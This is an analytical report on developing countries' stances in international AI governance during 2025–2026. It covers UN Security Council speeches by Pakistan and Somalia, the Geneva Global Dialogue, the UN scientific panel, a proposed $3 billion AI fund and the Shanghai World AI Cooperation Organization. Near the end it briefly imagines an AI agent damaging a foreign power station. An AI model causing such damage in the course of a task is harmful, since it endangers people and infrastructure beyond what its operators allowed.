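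Pakistan spoke mostly about AI in war. In 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, pointed to the use of autonomous munitions in regional clashes and said that AI lowers the threshold for using force, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. On 24 November 2026 its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command and communications, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). He also asked for restraint measures to reduce miscalculation and the risk of leaders having too little time to decide.

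Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed neighbour, so such a rule would both bind and benefit it. A ban on targeting command systems helps most where a country fears that a stronger rival could disable its arsenal before it could respond. But Russia and the United States own about 83% of the world's warheads (8,100 of an estimated 9,745), so most of the benefit would depend on them. Pakistan is also an example of a developing country that made human control of AI a security priority without needing a view on AGI, since software that cuts a general's decision time from 20 minutes to two is dangerous even if it can do nothing else.

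Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, asked the UN Security Council in 2025 for urgent international regulation of AI that would deliver both global security and equitable access, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*. He also warned of "digital colonialism" because Africa has so little data infrastructure. Sierra Leone and Algeria spoke at the same meeting.

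| Government | Human control and weapons | Access | A say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo, September 2026 | None reported | Avoid repeating past economic imbalances | Developing countries must help shape standards |
| Belize, September 2026 (General Assembly) | Critical systems could be exposed | Wider access to knowledge, better services | Fears dependence on rules made elsewhere |
| Pakistan, 2025 and November 2026 | Autonomous munitions; human control of nuclear decisions | Equitable development of technology | All states should take part |
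| Somalia, September 2025 | Regulation for global security | Equitable access | Fears "digital colonialism" |
| Sierra Leone, September 2025 | None reported | Past technologies harmed Africa | Global frameworks for fair governance |
| Algeria, September 2025 | None reported | Low internet coverage and data capacity | These gaps prevent fair participation |

All six governments raised access and a say in the rules. Pakistan gave the most detail on weapons, probably because it has a dangerous border. None of the reported remarks mentions superintelligence. The six are not a representative sample, and a delegate may have spoken on a subject marked "none reported".

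### The Geneva dialogue and the scientific panel

In 2025 the General Assembly gave governments that want a say in AI rules two places to seek it, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. Both are open to all member states and began work in 2026.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador, a developing country, and Estonia. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI's opportunities and risks, the divide between countries, international cooperation and human oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that he also spoke about AI chips moving from civilian use to the battlefield.

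The co-chairs described the problem mainly as one of access. In interviews before the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador said that some countries had strong infrastructure and research while others still struggled with connectivity. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said developing countries feared that AI would move too fast for them ever to catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, raised a different concern in the same interviews, warning that scientists cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

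López called the dialogue the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. It does not require any company to change a model, but preparing and attending might take only one person-month, or about 2% of a four-person team's year. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the next session is in New York in May 2027. A small country can avoid travel costs by sending the diplomats it already has there, though they may know little about AI.

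The scientific panel could save small governments more work. Its 40 experts serve from February 2026 to February 2029. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel, and its members include Balaraman Ravindran of India. Ressa described the panel's work as independent science "drawn from every region, and available to every government".

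A free assessment from people who don't work for a vendor or a foreign government is very useful to a ministry with no AI scientist. An official in Lusaka could not have investigated the Hugging Face break-in herself, but she can read the panel's brief on loss of control in an afternoon. The panel covers safety and access in the same reports, so she does not have to side with one over the other before reading them. But somebody in Lusaka still has to work out what the brief means for Zambian banks, because the panel cannot do that for 193 countries.

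### A fund without money

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems in developing countries. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

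Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, $3 billion would give each around $23 million. At an assumed $30,000 per advanced chip, one country's share would buy about 770 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That is far fewer than the 38,000 processors India's national programme was offering by early 2026, but Mills quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 such processors. The fund could make a large difference to a university in Dakar that wants to adapt an open-weight model or test one in Wolof, though it would not make any country a frontier developer.

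Guterres's list of uses for the fund does not mention safety testing. The fund could pay for some of it, since an engineer who adapts a model can also check whether it gives dangerous answers. A government that took the leaders' call seriously could ask for this explicitly, because the fund is the most obvious source of money for the evaluation capacity the leaders promised to all regions.

The fund first needs contributions. On 17 July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Mills reported that by 22 September the General Assembly had acted on the panel and the dialogue but not on the fund, and he doubted that the fund would ever have capital. A smaller scheme, a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, has moved faster, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it. Those centres could train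 officials, but the countries that most need training are the least likely to have a centre to nominate.

### Shanghai's offer

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organization will be an independent intergovernmental body outside the United Nations, headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

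The fullest public list of members is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, published by Supercar Blondie, a website better known for cars. The list is consistent with the regional totals in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, which reports ten African and twelve Asian members. The African members are Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (the list does not specify which), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan also signed. Apart from China, Russia and Oman, nearly all the members are developing countries.

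KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Mills says it emphasises technology transfer and development more than safety and rights. China also gains from the organisation. A member that trains its officials in Shanghai and runs its helplines on Chinese open models will probably find it easier to buy Chinese cloud services too. As the organisation's host and main builder, China is also likely to have a large influence on the technical standards the organisation promotes.

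None of this makes joining a mistake. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a natural development of China's earlier AI initiative. Membership costs Zambia little and might bring training or cheaper computing power, neither of which the UN fund can yet provide. So far the organisation has produced only an agreement, and Zambia's government should judge it by what it delivers.

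India, Bangladesh and Nigeria are not on the membership list. India, the developing country with the most AI capacity, also did not sign the leaders' call at its launch. It had hosted its own summit in February and may prefer forums where it helps set the agenda.

### Safety and access in the same speech

Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the leaders' call. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that the new organisation could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI. In September he asked UN members to explore an international institution for frontier AI. He may see one body as a source of technology and the other as a source of safety rules, or he may just want a place in whichever succeeds.

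These three governments evidently saw no conflict between asking for control of frontier AI and asking for access to AI. In their speeches, Mohamud wanted regulation to provide both security and fair access, and Briceño listed exposed critical systems and dependence in the same sentence. The General Assembly had already combined the two aims in 2024. An American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors, also called for helping developing countries get access. A Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, with more than 140 co-sponsors, followed a few months later. Both passed unanimously and were non-binding.

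It makes sense to join the two demands because both come from a government's lack of influence over how AI models are built, priced, tested or withdrawn. Taking part in those decisions would help with all the problems this causes, and Wagner's speech is mostly about gaining that role.

Another, less flattering explanation is that a leader can ask for stricter testing and wider access in the same speech without having to choose between them. She would have to choose if a treaty restricted the release of powerful open-weight models, or if a donor offered $5 million for either a safety laboratory or a computing centre. National budgets suggest that many governments would put access first. India's AI programme, for example, set aside far more for computing than for safety.

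About 25 developing countries joined the Shanghai organisation, and five signed the leaders' call. The difference is better evidence of who made an effort to win these countries over than of how much more they care about access. China had a year to recruit members and could offer them something, while Finland and Norway were asking for support on a page of principles.

Developing countries present safety and access as one demand, but access probably comes first when they spend. Their concern about safety can still be sincere. Kenya already helps test AI models with other countries' safety institutes, and Pakistan would care about a machine error in a nuclear crisis. But a safety proposal that offers nothing to clinics or universities will struggle to win their votes.

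### What had followed by late November

Among the new institutions, the panel has published reports, the dialogue has a date for its second session, and the Shanghai organisation has founding members. Far less has reached the ministries. The $3 billion fund was still a proposal in September, and the leaders promised access to evaluators in their call but did not fund any.

These meetings produced no binding rule on frontier AI either. The strongest legal steps in developing countries, such as Vietnam's requirement that people be able to intervene in AI decisions, came before the speeches. It would be unfair to expect a parliament to pass a law within two months of a speech, but a supplementary budget or a few new posts could have come sooner. Either would be a better sign of a change in priorities than another declaration.

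Before the Security Council met, officials from the United States and China, the two countries that build frontier AI, had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Arab News. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on incidents as one result of the week. A notification system would give Chinese officials someone to call if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station. Bangladesh's central bank would have no equivalent contact unless the shared incident reporting in the leaders' call became a working system that included Bangladesh.

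Developing countries have two chances to press for that in 2027, at the dialogue in New York in May and during Britain's presidency of the G20. Britain says AI will be central to its presidency. South Africa, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye are all in the G20. Lesotho is not, although it is a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai.
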